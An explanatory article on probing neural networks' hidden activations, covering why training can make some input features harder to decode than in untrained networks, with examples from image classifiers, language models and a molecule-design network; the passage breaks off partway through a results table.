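# Why training can make a network's input harder to decode from its hidden activations

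## What a probe measures and why the untrained network is the baseline

A neural network turns an input, such as an image or a sentence, into an output by passing it through a series of layers. Each layer produces a list of numbers, called hidden activations, which the next layer takes as input. People can't interpret these numbers by reading them, so researchers study what information they contain by training a probe, a much smaller model that predicts a chosen property of the input from the activations alone.

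Training usually makes the property that a network learns to report easier to decode from its activations. But it can make other properties harder to decode, so that a probe does better on the network when its weights are still random than after training.

In *What shapes feature representations?*, Hermann and Lampinen (2020) generated 3,250 images, each showing a large letter built out of small copies of a different letter, and ran them through AlexNet, a standard image classifier, before any training. A linear probe fitted to the activations of the last convolutional layer identified either letter with more than 60% accuracy, compared with 4.3% for guessing. They then trained AlexNet to name the large letter. This made the large letter easier to decode and the small letter harder to decode than in the untrained network, even though the images still showed both. The probe still identified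 the small letter more often than chance. When they trained AlexNet on the small letter instead, the large letter became harder to decode.

### Activations, random weights and probes

In the simplest kind of layer, the activations $h$ come from the previous layer's numbers $x$ by the rule $h = \mathrm{ReLU}(Wx + b)$, where $W$ is a table of weights, $b$ is a list of offsets, and ReLU replaces every negative number with zero. Before training, the software fills $W$ with random numbers (random initialisation). Training then repeatedly feeds in examples, measures the error of the output with a loss function, and shifts every weight slightly in the direction that lowers the loss. An ordinary loss of this kind depends only on the output, so any ease of decoding the input from the middle layers is a by-product.

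An untrained network's random weights still define a specific function, and two different images will usually produce different activations.

The word "probe" goes back to *Understanding intermediate layers using linear classifier probes* (Alain and Bengio, 2016), which compares probes to thermometers placed at many points in the network. To train a probe, one freezes the network's weights, runs a set of inputs through it, and records the activations $h$ at one layer. Only the probe is then trained, to predict the known value of the property from $h$. If the property is a category, such as a letter, a linear probe computes $\mathrm{softmax}(Wh + b)$, which gives a probability for each possible answer. If it is a number, such as a position, the linear probe is ordinary linear regression. A non-linear probe replaces the linear map with a small neural network.

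The score has to come from held-out data, meaning inputs that played no part in fitting the probe. Early layers of large image classifiers can have millions of activations, and a probe with that many adjustable weights can fit even random labels on its own training examples. For categories the usual score is accuracy, which one reads against chance. For numbers it is the coefficient of determination,

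$$R^2 = 1 - \frac{\sum_i (z_i - \hat z_i)^2}{\sum_i (z_i - \bar z)^2},$$

where $z_i$ is the true value for input $i$, $\hat z_i$ is the probe's prediction and $\bar z$ is the average. A perfect probe scores 1. A probe that does no better than always guessing the average scores 0, and on held-out data a bad one can go below that. Decodability, from here on, means this kind of score: how well a stated kind of probe predicts a stated property on held-out data.

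### Whether the information is there, whether a probe can get it, whether the network uses it

People run these questions together constantly, and the puzzle looks much stranger than it is when they do.

Presence is a matter for Shannon's information theory. The mutual information between a property $Z$ and activations $H$ is $I(Z;H) = H(Z) - H(Z \mid H)$, the amount by which knowing the activations reduces uncertainty about the property, given unlimited computing power to work it out. (The letter $H$ in front of a bracket stands for entropy, the standard measure of uncertainty.) If the property determines or influences the input $X$, and each layer depends only on the layer before, then the data processing inequality holds:

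$$I(Z;X) \ge I(Z;H_1) \ge I(Z;H_2) \ge \dots$$

A layer can preserve or lose information about the input, but it can never add any. Pimentel, Valvoda and colleagues (2020), in *Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure*, applied this to BERT, a language model that turns each word of a sentence into a vector. If no two sentences give the same vectors, one can in principle recover the sentence from its vectors, so the vectors hold exactly as much information about grammar as the sentence does. Their proof does not depend on training, so it also holds for a BERT with random weights, provided that different sentences still get different vectors. In that case, testing whether the information is present cannot distinguish a trained network from an untrained one.

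Extraction is what a probe measures. Alain and Bengio illustrate the difference with a photograph of a lion beside a dump of raw image data: the dump holds more information, but only the photograph would get anyone to run in time. Xu, Zhao and colleagues (2020), in *A Theory of Usable Information Under Computational Constraints*, turned this intuition into a definition. Fix a family $\mathcal V$ of allowed predictors, for instance all linear ones, with the technical condition that a predictor may always ignore its input. The uncertainty that remains about $Z$ for someone restricted to that family is the lowest average log-loss any member can reach,

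$$H_{\mathcal V}(Z \mid H) = \inf_{f \in \mathcal V} \mathbb E\left[-\log f[h](z)\right],$$

and the usable information, or $\mathcal V$-information, is the improvement over predicting with no activations at all:

$$I_{\mathcal V}(H \to Z) = H_{\mathcal V}(Z \mid \varnothing) - H_{\mathcal V}(Z \mid H).$$

If $\mathcal V$ contains every possible predictor, usable information equals Shannon's mutual information. If $\mathcal V$ contains only linear predictors with Gaussian noise of a fixed size, usable information equals $R^2$ times the variance of the property. So the $R^2$ of a linear probe estimates the information that linear predictors can use, up to a constant factor that is the same for the trained and untrained networks.

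Processing data can increase its usable information, so usable information does not obey the data processing inequality. Xu and colleagues give the example of an encrypted message, which holds the same Shannon information as its plain text. A reader who cannot break the code can use only the plain text, so encryption destroys usable information and decryption creates it.

Something similar can happen inside a network with two binary numbers. Let $a$ and $b$ be independent coin flips, each 0 or 1, and let $c$ be 1 when they differ and 0 when they agree. Suppose an early layer holds $(a, b)$ and a later layer holds $(a, c)$. Computing the later layer takes only three ReLU units and a linear map. Two units compute $c$, which equals $\mathrm{ReLU}(a-b) + \mathrm{ReLU}(b-a)$, and the third carries $a$ along. The later layer still contains all the information about $b$, since $a$ and $c$ together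 determine it. On the early layer, a linear probe predicts $b$ with $R^2 = 1$ but $c$ with $R^2 = 0$, because neither $a$ nor $b$ alone correlates with $c$. On the later layer, the scores are reversed. A non-linear probe can predict both perfectly from either layer. If the task needs $c$, a network that learns this arrangement has improved, even though a linear probe for $b$ now scores 0 on the later layer.

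A probe can show that a feature is linearly decodable, but not that the network uses it. *A Survey on the Linear Representation Hypothesis* (Lee, Canby and colleagues, 2026) reviews work on the idea that networks encode features as directions in activation space, and distinguishes the formation of a representation from its use. To show that later layers rely on a feature, one has to alter the activations along the relevant direction and check that the output changes as it should. Hermann and Lampinen could decode the colour of a pictured object perfectly from the last convolutional layer of an untrained AlexNet with random weights, even though that network was not doing any task for which colour could be useful.

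### The training gap

The comparison this subject turns on is a subtraction. Take one architecture, one layer, one property, one kind of probe and one set of inputs. Measure decodability with the trained weights and again with random weights. The second number is the untrained baseline, and the difference

$$\Delta = D_{\text{trained}} - D_{\text{untrained}}$$

is the training gap. It is negative when training made the property harder to decode.

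A probe score is weak evidence about learning without the baseline, because the baseline can be very high. On MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits, Alain and Bengio fitted probes along a small convolutional network before training and found that the error fell from 8% at the input to 2% after the random layers. Without that check, the 98% accuracy would seem to be a result of training. *Is a Linear Probe Evidence of a Linear Representation?* (Kutluozen, Internò and Klindt, 2026) reports a simulation in which a network with random weights and about 100 hidden units let a linear probe recover two underlying variables with an $R^2$ near 1, as well as the trained network did. The theory of random features predicts this for wide enough layers. Or suppose a probe reads colour with 90% accuracy from a network trained to recognise shapes, where chance is 14%. If the same probe scored 100% before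 training, then training lowered the accuracy by ten points, even though the 90% alone would suggest that the network learned to represent colour.

The gap cannot be positive when the baseline is already 100%, no matter how much training helped the network represent the property. It also varies with the random initial weights, so a small gap from a single run is weak evidence. Finally, it depends on the kind of probe: in the coin-flip example, a trained network that had moved from $(a, b)$ to $(a, c)$ would show a gap of $-1$ for $b$ under a linear probe and 0 under a non-linear one. A negative gap alone therefore doesn't show whether training removed the information or only rearranged it.

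### How powerful a probe should be

Researchers have long disagreed about whether probes should be linear. Alain and Bengio used linear probes partly because a classifier's last layer is itself linear, so training pushes the earlier layers to make the classes linearly separable, and partly because fitting a linear probe is a convex problem with no bad local solutions. Other researchers used non-linear probes because useful properties might not be encoded linearly.

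Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, worried that a strong probe can learn the task by itself. They tested probes on ELMo, an earlier language model, using part-of-speech tagging, where the probe labels each word as a noun, verb and so on. For a control task, they gave each word in the vocabulary a random tag that stayed the same wherever the word appeared. Grammar couldn't predict these tags, so the probe had to memorise them. They defined selectivity as accuracy on the real task minus accuracy on the control task. A linear probe scored 97.2% on the real tags and 71.2% on the random ones, a selectivity of 26.0. A probe with one hidden layer scored 97.3% and 92.8%, a selectivity of 4.5. The hidden layer improved accuracy on the real tags by only 0.1 points but made the probe much better at memorising random ones.

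Their comparison of two ELMo layers is more relevant to the training gap. With a linear probe, the first layer had higher accuracy than the second (97.2% against 96.6%) but lower selectivity (26.0 against 31.4). Hewitt and Liang suggest that the first layer gives easier access to the identity of each word, which helps a probe memorise. Training could likewise make a property harder to decode by weakening a convenient correlate of it.

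Pimentel and colleagues argued that "the representation encodes it" and "the probe learned it" are not rival explanations. If probing is meant to estimate mutual information, any probe gives a lower bound and a better probe gives a tighter one, so one should use the strongest available. They also objected that selectivity penalises memorisation, which is a real part of knowing a language. Yet their own results still depended on how easily a probe could extract the information. They compared BERT with fastText, a simpler method that gives each word one fixed vector regardless of context. In theory, BERT's vectors hold at least as much information about a word's part of speech as fastText's. But in six of the eleven languages, BERT's estimated gain over fastText was zero or slightly negative, with the lowest at $-4.2\%$ for Turkish. They attributed this to the difficulty of fitting the probes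 on finite data. Even a strong probe therefore measures the information it can use given the amount of data it was trained on. Pimentel and colleagues concluded that the field should define ease of extraction properly, but did not attempt this themselves.

Later work questioned both positions. *An information theoretic view on selecting linguistic probes* (2020) argued that controlling the labels, as Hewitt and Liang did, is equivalent to controlling the representations, as Pimentel and colleagues did, as long as the control is random. *Probing via Prompting* (2022) reported a probe that scored 74.48% on a control task, which made it appear the least selective of those compared, although it was the most selective in the paper's other tests. This casts doubt on the assumption that success on random labels can only come from the probe. Control tasks are still used, and *Chain-of-Thought Hidden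 States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) adapts them to the hidden states of current language models.

Lee and colleagues (2026) describe the two sides as largely answering different questions. A strong probe is better for finding out whether information is present. A linear probe tests whether the information is linearly decodable, so its failure does not show that the information is absent. Between these two tests, one can measure how complex a decoder, or how much training data, is needed to reach a given accuracy, but there is no agreed cutoff. *Deep Minds and Shallow Probes* (Lee and Kondor, 2026) proposes that a family of probes should not depend on the coordinates in which a network happens to store its activations. It proves that, for a single score, the only families that satisfy this and stay finite in size are polynomials up to some fixed degree. Linear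 probes are the simplest useful case, but the argument does not single them out, and degree-2 probes did much better on one grammatical-agreement task. It is sensible to report the training gap for a linear and a non-linear probe side by side.

### Input features and state variables

The choice of what to probe for matters as much as the choice of probe. The letters and colours in Hermann and Lampinen's images are input features, which are properties fixed by a single input. A state variable is a property of an environment that the network may have to infer from a history of inputs, as when it infers a ball's velocity from a series of video frames.

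Training can affect input features and computed state variables differently. Random layers often preserve an input feature in a form that a linear probe can read, so the untrained baseline is high. If the task doesn't need that feature, little in training keeps it readable, and probe accuracy can drop below the baseline. A state variable that takes several steps to compute is less likely to be linearly readable in a random network, but training tends to make the network compute it if the task depends on it. Some variables don't fit neatly into either group. A velocity is just the difference of two positions, so if the network receives both positions as plain numbers, a random layer may already reveal it well enough.

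The board in the game Othello is a harder case. Players place discs and flip their opponent's, so a network that receives only the list of moves has to work out which discs are where. Lee and colleagues describe a 2023 experiment by Nanda and colleagues on a network trained on such lists. Linear probes for whether a disc was black or white reached only 62–75% accuracy, while probes for whether it belonged to the player about to move reached 99%. The network had computed the board, but a linear probe for colour alone would have missed most of it. Whose disc it is depends on its colour and on whose turn it is, combined the same way that $a$ and $b$ combine into $c$ in the coin-flip example.

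## Why untrained networks already reveal so much about their input

A layer with random weights scrambles every input in the same way. Two images that share a colour or a position therefore tend to share something in their activations, which a probe can learn to detect from examples. If the layer is wide, a linear map can often undo the scrambling.

### What a random layer does

Take one layer of $d$ ReLU units without offsets, and let the weight vectors $w_1, \dots, w_d$ be independent draws from a standard normal distribution. Unit $i$ outputs $\mathrm{ReLU}(w_i \cdot x)$. For any given input about half the units output zero, which looks like a serious loss. But $\mathrm{ReLU}(t) = (t + |t|)/2$, and if one multiplies each output by its own weight vector and averages over the random weights, the $|t|$ part cancels, because $w$ and $-w$ are equally likely. What remains is

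$$\mathbb E_w\left[w\,\mathrm{ReLU}(w \cdot x)\right] = \tfrac{1}{2}x.$$

Adding up $w_i\,\mathrm{ReLU}(w_i \cdot x)$ over all units and multiplying by $2/d$ gives roughly $x$, with an error that shrinks as the layer gets wider. This sum is a linear readout, so whatever a linear probe can predict from the raw input, it can predict almost as well from a wide enough random layer.

The layer also lets a linear probe read new properties of the input. Suppose the input is a single number and the units have random offsets. Each unit then outputs a ramp, flat at zero on one side of a random point and sloping on the other. A weighted sum of ramps is a line that can bend at each of those points, and with enough bends it can follow any smooth curve. A linear probe on the layer can therefore predict $x^2$, which a probe on $x$ can't do because it can only fit a straight line. This also works when the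 input has many dimensions and the ramps face in random directions, but it takes more units.

### The random-features theorem

The general result goes back to Ali Rahimi and Benjamin Recht, who in 2007 proposed random features as a faster substitute for kernel methods. A kernel $\kappa(x, x')$ is a function that scores how similar two inputs are, and a kernel method predicts a value for a new input from its similarity to the training examples. This is slow when there are many examples. Rahimi and Recht instead computed a list of random features for each input, so that the dot product of two inputs' lists approximates the kernel. An ordinary linear fit on these features then gives nearly the same predictions as the kernel method.

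Kutluozen and colleagues restate the result for probes. Let $z(x) = (z_1(x), \dots, z_k(x))$ be the properties to decode. Their Proposition 1 needs these conditions:

- The inputs form a compact set, and $\kappa$ is continuous, bounded and positive-definite.
- Each random feature $\psi_\omega(x)$, where $\omega$ stands for its random weights, never exceeds $K$ in size, and $\mathbb E_\omega[\psi_\omega(x)\psi_\omega(x')] = \kappa(x,x')$.
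- Each property $z_j$ belongs to the kernel's function space (its reproducing kernel Hilbert space, roughly everything that weighted sums of $\kappa$ can build) and has a norm of at most $R$ there. For the usual kernels, smooth functions have small norms and functions that change sharply have large ones.

Now draw $d$ features independently and let $f_{\text{rand}}(x)$ be the list of their values divided by $\sqrt d$. If

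$$d \ge \frac{k K^2 R^2}{\epsilon\,\delta},$$

then with probability at least $1-\delta$ there is a linear map $W$ for which $\mathbb E_x \|W f_{\text{rand}}(x) - z(x)\|^2 \le \epsilon$.

The proof uses the fact that $z_j$ lies in the function space, so it equals a weighted average over all possible random features: $z_j(x) = \mathbb E_\omega[\beta_j(\omega)\,\psi_\omega(x)]$. The layer's $d$ features are a random sample of these, so their weighted average estimates $z_j(x)$ with an expected squared error of at most $K^2R^2/d$. Adding the errors of all $k$ properties and applying Markov's inequality gives the bound. The features never depend on $z$, so the network doesn't need to learn anything about $z$ to make it decodable.

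For two properties with $K = R = 1$, an error of 0.01 and 95% confidence, the formula gives 4,000 features. This is a worst-case figure, and the real requirement is often much lower. The theorem guarantees only that a good $W$ exists, not that a probe will find it from a few thousand examples. For a property that depends on fine detail in the input, $R$ may also be so large that no practical network is wide enough. Finding out whether ordinary networks are wide enough for ordinary properties requires measurement.

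### Perfect probe scores without training

Kutluozen and colleagues ran a test of this kind in the simulation mentioned in the previous section. They drew two numbers $z = (z_1, z_2)$ uniformly from a square and hid them in 256 cosines, $x_j = \cos(w_j \cdot z + b_j)$, with fixed random $w_j$ and $b_j$. A linear function of $z$ explains only about a quarter of the cosines' variance. The cosines were the input to a network of the form $W_2\,\mathrm{ReLU}(W_1 x + b_1) + b_2$, with widths from 4 to 1,024. The researchers left one version at its random weights and trained the others, together with a linear readout, for 2,000 steps to predict $z$.

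With random weights, the $R^2$ of a linear probe for $z$ rose smoothly with width and came close to 1 at a width of about 100, where the training gap closed. Yet training had changed the activations drastically, as we can see by predicting the activations from $z$ instead.

Reverse predictivity is the share of the variance of the activations that a linear function of the properties explains:

$$R^2_{\text{rev}} = \frac{\sum_j \mathrm{Var}(\hat h_j)}{\sum_j \mathrm{Var}(h_j)},$$

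where $h_j$ is the $j$-th activation and $\hat h_j$ is the best prediction of it that a linear function of $z$ can make.

Suppose a layer has 100 activations of equal variance. Two are the properties, and the other 98 are uncorrelated with them. A linear probe has an $R^2$ of 1, but reverse predictivity is only 0.02 because the properties predict just two of the 100 activations. At a width of 1,024, the random network in the simulation had a reverse predictivity of about 0.2. The trained network reached 0.7841 without weight decay, a penalty on large weights, and 0.9935 with it. All three networks had a probe $R^2$ of 1.000. Kutluozen and colleagues had expected weight decay to matter, because a readout needs large weights to recover $z$ from directions in which the activations barely vary. Penalising those weights pushes $z$ into the directions with the most variance. In the network with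 weight decay, two directions carried 99.57% of the variance, compared with about 25% in the random network.

They give the name "linear world model" to the arrangement that the simulation reached with weight decay. Write $\tilde z$ for the properties after rescaling them to be uncorrelated with unit variance. A network's activations $f$ form a linear world model of $z$ with residual level $\sigma^2$ if

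$$f(x) = W\tilde z(x) + \mu + \varepsilon(x), \qquad \mathbb E\|\varepsilon(x)\|^2 \le \sigma^2 \|W\|_F^2,$$

where $\mu$ is a constant and $\varepsilon$ is uncorrelated with $\tilde z$. The term $\|W\|_F^2$, the sum of the squared entries of $W$, is the variance that the properties account for, so a small $\sigma^2$ means that little else is going on in the layer. This asks for much more than decodability, and it is narrower than what most people mean by a world model, a matter for a later section.

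Reverse predictivity is one of their three tests for a linear world model. Another, spectral concentration, takes as many leading principal components of the activations as there are independent properties, rescales them to equal variance, and measures how much of their variance the properties explain linearly. The third fits a probe under one condition and scores it under another. In the simulation, they fitted the probe on points near the centre of the square and tested it further out, where it scored 0.89 on the random network of width 1,024 and at least 0.996 on the trained ones. A low score on any of the tests counts against a linear world model of those properties, but high scores don't prove that there is one.

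### Image networks

Recovering the properties of real images is harder than recovering two numbers from some cosines. Kutluozen and colleagues built SVG-World, a set of cartoon scenes, by placing four people and two animals at random positions and drawing every scene in two styles, underwater and Wild West. They probed for the twelve position coordinates in six pretrained vision transformers and in untrained copies of them. They also used three standard collections of computer-generated images with known properties, and added an older convolutional network, ResNet-50. The table gives the $R^2$ of linear probes on ResNet-50, on DINOv3-B/16 (one of the transformers), and on the raw pixels of the shrunken images.

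| Images | Raw pixels | DINOv3, untrained | DINOv3, pretrained | ResNet-50, untrained | ResNet-50, pretrained |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SVG-World | 0.995 | 0.66 | 0.91 | 0.95 | 0.93 |
| 3D Shapes | 0.998 | 0.96 | 0.96 | 0.99 | 0.88 |
| MPI3D-realistic | 0.64 | 0.61 | 0.85 | 0.68 | 0.79 |
| dSprites | 0.50 | 0.16 | 0.42 | 0.19 | 0.24 |

The pixel column explains much of the rest of the table. In SVG-World and 3D Shapes, a linear probe can predict the properties almost perfectly from the pixels, so an untrained network only has to preserve that information. The untrained ResNet-50 preserved nearly all of it, and pretraining lowered its score on both sets, by 0.02 and 0.11. In MPI3D-realistic and dSprites, where the properties were harder to decode from the pixels, pretraining raised both networks' scores. The columns are not strictly comparable, because the pixel probe had more inputs (3,072,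 against 768 for this transformer and 2,048 for ResNet-50). The untrained ResNet-50 is also an awkward control. Its normalisation layers were never calibrated on data, so the researchers leave it out of their counts.

The untrained transformer scored much lower than the pretrained one on SVG-World, especially on the animals, which are small. Probes decoded the positions better from all six transformers after pretraining, scoring 0.86 to 0.91 against 0.45 to 0.74 before. Their penalty, which strongly affects the untrained scores, was tuned separately for each network. The results also differed by size on an earlier test set of single cartoon faces. The untrained DINOv3 matched the pretrained one on the position and radius of the face and on skin colour, with $R^2$ above 0.85. For the shape of the eyes and mouth and for eye colour, it scored at most 0.23, while the pretrained network scored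 between 0.67 and 0.99. Untrained networks can therefore be expected to score high on properties that change many pixels at once, but not on every property of the picture.

None of the pretrained transformers came near a linear world model. On SVG-World their reverse predictivity was 0.17 to 0.26, compared with 0.02 to 0.03 for untrained networks. Part of the shortfall is unavoidable, since twelve coordinates can't explain more variance than the twelve largest principal components do, but the pretrained networks reached only 26% to 38% of that maximum. Results with the second drawing style were similar for DINOv3. When the researchers fitted a probe on one style and tested it on the other, its predictions correlated with the true positions at 0.46 after pretraining and 0.10 before. For CLIP, a transformer trained on images with captions, the correlations were nearly equal (0.34 after and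 0.31 before).

Reverse predictivity can't replace the untrained baseline either. On 3D Shapes, it was 0.67 for the untrained DINOv3 and 0.11 for the pretrained one. With one object on a plain background, a few properties account for most of the variation between pixels, and they also account for most of the variation in the activations of a random network that stays close to its input. Writing the same properties in a different numerical form also changed the sign of two of the six comparisons between transformers on the standard collections.

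### A network that designs molecules

The clearest case of training making no difference to a probe comes from chemistry. In *Interpreting GFlowNets for Drug Discovery*, A S, Ranasinghe and Tam (2026) studied SynFlowNet, a network that builds molecules step by step from purchasable ingredients and known reactions. Training rewarded it for building molecules that scored highly on a standard formula for drug-likeness. Using 32,054 molecules, they fitted linear probes for eleven chemical properties to the 256 activations that summarise each molecule. The probes reached an $R^2$ of 0.996 for molecular size and perfectly separated molecules with and without a halogen atom. Classification probes fitted to random labels performed at chance, so memorisation did not explain the high scores.

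The experiment was then repeated on the same architecture with random weights. This untrained network scored within 0.036 of the trained one on every property, and marginally better on size and weight, which are practically the same quantity here. Training helped most with flexibility, a count of the bonds that can rotate, where it raised the score by 0.036. On drug-likeness, the property the training rewarded, the trained network scored 0.586 and the untrained one 0.581, a difference smaller than the variation between repeated fits of the probe.

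All of these properties follow from the molecule's diagram, which the network receives as input. A linear probe on simple counts and fingerprints from standard chemistry software, with no neural network, did better than the trained network on four of the eleven properties. Training must have changed something, since the trained SynFlowNet produces high-scoring molecules and the untrained one can't. A S and colleagues conclude that probes of this kind can't detect the change. The original trained weights no longer exist, so nobody can check other layers. They also used only one random initialisation, though a few more probably wouldn't turn a gap of 0.005 into a large one.

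Drug-likeness also shows that training can add nothing even when the baseline is not near 1. The formula combines simpler quantities non-linearly, and even the probe on the chemistry software's output reached only 0.61, so a linear probe may have had little more to recover.

### Language models: words and combinations of words

The easiest property for a language model to preserve is which word is present. The model looks up a vector for each token (a word or piece of a word), and even if the vectors are random, a given token always gets the same one.

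In *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025) found this with sparse autoencoders rather than probes. A sparse autoencoder is a small network that learns to rebuild a model's activations from a large dictionary of directions, using only a few for each token. Researchers hope that each direction will correspond to a concept. To check this at scale, they have a language model describe the text that activates a direction, then measure how well a language model can recognise such text from the description. Heap and colleagues trained sparse autoencoders on Pythia language models with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters, and on copies with random weights. For the largest model, the descriptions scored about as well on the random copies as on the trained model. The gap was wider for the smaller models.

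A control experiment shows that the high scores depend on each token having a consistent vector. It kept the trained weights but replaced each token's vector with fresh random noise, so that a token no longer had the same vector each time it appeared, and the scores fell almost to chance. The model with random weights, whose tokens did have consistent vectors, had given descriptions that worked.

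The directions themselves differed, however, in a way the quality score did not capture. Heap and colleagues measured how widely each direction's activity was spread across different tokens. In the random copies, directions at every depth tended to respond to only one or a few tokens. In the trained models, they responded to more and more tokens in later layers, as one would expect if they represented something more abstract.

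Combinations of features are a harder test for random weights. The simplest is the exclusive or (XOR). In the coin-flip example, $c$ is the XOR of $a$ and $b$, and no linear probe could read it from those two alone. The forum post *What's up with LLMs representing XORs of arbitrary features* describes an experiment on LLaMA-2-13B, a language model from Meta, with 3,000 statements such as "The city of Oslo is not in Venezuela". The experimenter put "Alice:" in front of half of them and "Bob:" in front of the rest. A linear probe predicted almost perfectly whether a statement either began with "Alice" or contained the word "not", but not both, even though it is hard to think of any reason for a language model to compute this.

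A big network has so many directions that one may simply fit the XOR (whether exactly one of "Alice" and "not" is present) by accident. To test this explanation, the experimenter shuffled the numbers inside each of the model's weight tables, which destroys what the model has learned but keeps the general statistics of the weights. Linear probes on this reset network could still detect "Alice" and "not" individually. Training had made the XOR readable, since probes on the reset network scored no better than 75% on it, and a probe can reach 75% by predicting "yes" whenever either word is present, which is right in three of the four cases.

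This is compatible with the random-features theorem, even though an XOR is a function of the input. When only two features vary, a random layer does make their XOR readable, because $c = a + b - 2\,\mathrm{ReLU}(a+b-1)$ and a handful of random units can stand in for that ReLU. But text varies in thousands of ways. Just 200 independent binary features form 19,900 pairs, whose XORs are all uncorrelated with one another. The $R^2$ scores of uncorrelated properties can't add up to more than the number of activations, which is 5,120 in LLaMA-2-13B, so the average XOR could have an $R^2$ of at most 0.26. Random weights are unlikely to favour the pair that somebody probes for. Consistent with this, a commenter on the post who passed artificial inputs through ten random layers found that XORs became readable only if the input contained many copies of each feature.

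A trained network can't make every XOR readable either, and the finding has not held up everywhere. Another commenter tried a similar test on a different model, combining the name with the sentiment of a product review, and got more than 90% on the separate features but at most 75% on their XOR. In the Pythia model with 70 million parameters, a probe beat 75% only in the last layer and only at training step 16,000. It is still unclear why LLaMA-2-13B makes useless combinations readable at all. One suggestion from the discussion is that the features interfere with each other. If the model represents "Alice" slightly differently when "not" is also present, a probe can detect the difference.

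### Little room above the baseline

The trained model and the reset one differ so clearly on the XOR because the untrained baseline left room for improvement. The training gap can be at most $1 - D_{\text{untrained}}$, so when random layers already preserve a property well, training can barely raise the score, though it can still lower it. Wider networks usually have higher baselines, which leaves even less room for improvement. For ResNet-50 on 3D Shapes, training could have raised the score by at most 0.01, and the actual pretraining lowered it by 0.11.

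## Image classifiers: which features become harder to decode

The drop on ResNet-50 is hard to interpret because nobody controlled which image features were useful for its pretraining task. A cleaner test is to train a network to classify artificial images by just one of several features that vary independently. Hermann and Lampinen built two datasets of such images, and their experiments are still the clearest evidence that training can make an input feature harder to decode than it is from an untrained network.

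### Features the task does not need

The large letters made of smaller letters form the Navon dataset, named after David Navon, who used such figures in a 1977 study of visual perception. The dataset shows each of the 650 pairs of different letters at five positions, with the large letter and the small ones tilted independently by up to 45 degrees. The other dataset, Trifeature, has 100,000 images, each showing one of ten shapes in one of ten textures and one of ten colours, at a random place and angle.

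For every task, Hermann and Lampinen held back from training three values of each feature that the network was not being trained to classify. A network learning to classify colour, for example, might be trained on images without triangles, squares or circles, then validated on images of those shapes. They kept the weights from the point in training with the best validation accuracy. This favours networks whose colour predictions don't depend on shape, so the set-up may lower the decodability of shape more than ordinary training would.

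They trained AlexNet and ResNet-50 and fitted linear probes to the upper layers of each. In AlexNet, they probed the last convolutional layer, which applies the same small filters at every position in the image, and the two fully connected layers after it, where every unit receives all the activations of the layer before. In ResNet-50, they probed just before and just after the final pooling step, which averages each filter's output over the whole image.

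Decoding accuracy from the untrained networks varied a lot between these layers. On the Navon images, it was more than 60% in untrained AlexNet's last convolutional layer and fell through the fully connected layers, but stayed above chance. In the untrained ResNet-50, it was about 25% before pooling and slightly lower after. On Trifeature, where chance is 14.3%, colour was perfectly decodable from both untrained networks. Shape was harder to decode than colour, and texture was harder than shape, in ResNet-50 and in every AlexNet layer probed.

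Part of the decline inside AlexNet probably comes from its narrow fully connected layers. Hermann and Lampinen reduced them to 95 units for the letters and 29 for Trifeature, and a random layer preserves its input well only if it is wide. They leave the effect of width as an open question.

Training made the target feature easier to decode wherever accuracy was not already 100%, and a probe could then read that feature well from every layer. The other features became harder to decode than in the untrained networks, but accuracy stayed above chance. This happened with both networks and both collections. In both the trained and untrained AlexNet, these other features were easiest to decode from the last convolutional layer and became harder to decode in each layer after it.

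The scores are averages over five networks, each trained on a different split of the data. Hermann and Lampinen used the same initial weights across experiments, so the spread between the five mostly reflects the choice of training images rather than random initialization.

### Features that predict the label and still become harder to decode

Hermann and Lampinen tested whether training preserves every feature that helps with the task. They made versions of Trifeature in which two features always went together (for example, every triangle might be red and every trapezoid orange), so a network could get the label right from either one. They fitted the probes on images in which the features varied independently, so a probe for shape couldn't score well by using colour.

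When shape and colour both predicted the label, colour was almost perfectly decodable from the trained AlexNet and shape was much less decodable. In the last convolutional layer and the first fully connected layer, shape was harder to decode than in an untrained AlexNet. When shape and texture both predicted the label, shape was easier to decode than texture, and texture was harder to decode in the last convolutional layer than in an untrained AlexNet. In ResNet-50, colour was also easier to decode than shape, and shape was easier to decode than texture.

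In each pair, the feature that was easier to decode before training was also easier to decode afterward. Once the network gets the label right from colour, the error is small, and so are the weight changes that could have strengthened shape. This would explain why shape didn't improve, but not why it became harder to decode.

Other experiments used weaker links, in which one feature always gave the label and a second feature matched it only some of the time. With a matching probability of 0.5, for example, half of the triangles would be red and the rest some other colour. Even when the second feature was moderately informative about the label, its decodability generally stayed level or fell below its baseline, and the size of the drop hardly depended on the strength of the link. Its decodability ended slightly above the baseline only at a matching probability of 0.9.

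Another experiment trained a small fully connected network on lists of 32 binary digits instead of images. Half of the digits carried an easy feature, which a linear probe can read from the input. The other half carried a hard feature, the XOR of two digits, which matched the label 90% of the time. Even when the easy feature matched the label only 80% of the time, the network relied on it more than on the hard one. Probes could reliably decode the hard feature only from networks that used it, and non-linear probes did little better than linear ones.

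The hard feature was at chance before training, and training did not make it decodable, so this is not another negative training gap. The individual digits, which are plainly input features, remained decodable with about 80% accuracy even when the half they belonged to did not help predict the label.

These drops are also small compared with what the networks retained. Hermann and Lampinen compared whole layers of two networks by checking whether the same pairs of images produced similar activations in both. Networks trained on different features resembled an untrained network more than they resembled each other.

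### Recovering everything a layer receives

Letters and coloured shapes are far simpler than photographs, and a probe for shape doesn't measure whether other features can be decoded. In *Layer-Wise Input Recoverability in Deep Neural Networks*, Spiridonov, Rahmansetayesh and Baldi (2026) tried to reconstruct a layer's entire input from its output, so they didn't have to choose which features to test.

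They did this one convolutional layer at a time. Each filter covers a small patch of $K \times K$ positions, and at each position the layer receives $C_{\text{in}}$ numbers, one per channel. A patch is therefore a list of $d = C_{\text{in}}K^2$ numbers, which the layer turns into $C_{\text{out}}$ numbers, one for each filter. The researchers fitted a linear map from the $C_{\text{out}}$ outputs back to the $d$ inputs, using one patch from each of 40,000 images, and measured its $R^2$ on patches from 8,000 other images. They call this score recoverability. Then they gave the layer random weights, recalibrated its normalisation, and repeated the measurement on the same patches. The difference,

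$$R^2_{\text{pre}} - R^2_{\text{rand}},$$

is a training gap for that layer alone.

The test covered nine networks trained on ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs, and two architectures trained on the smaller CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100 collections, which have 10 and 100 classes. The table gives the mean gap over each network's layers. The root-mean-square gap measures the typical size of a single layer's gap, whatever its sign.

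| Network | Mean gap | Root-mean-square gap | Layers with the same sign as the mean |
|---|---|---|---|
| AlexNet | −0.103 | 0.114 | 5 of 5 |
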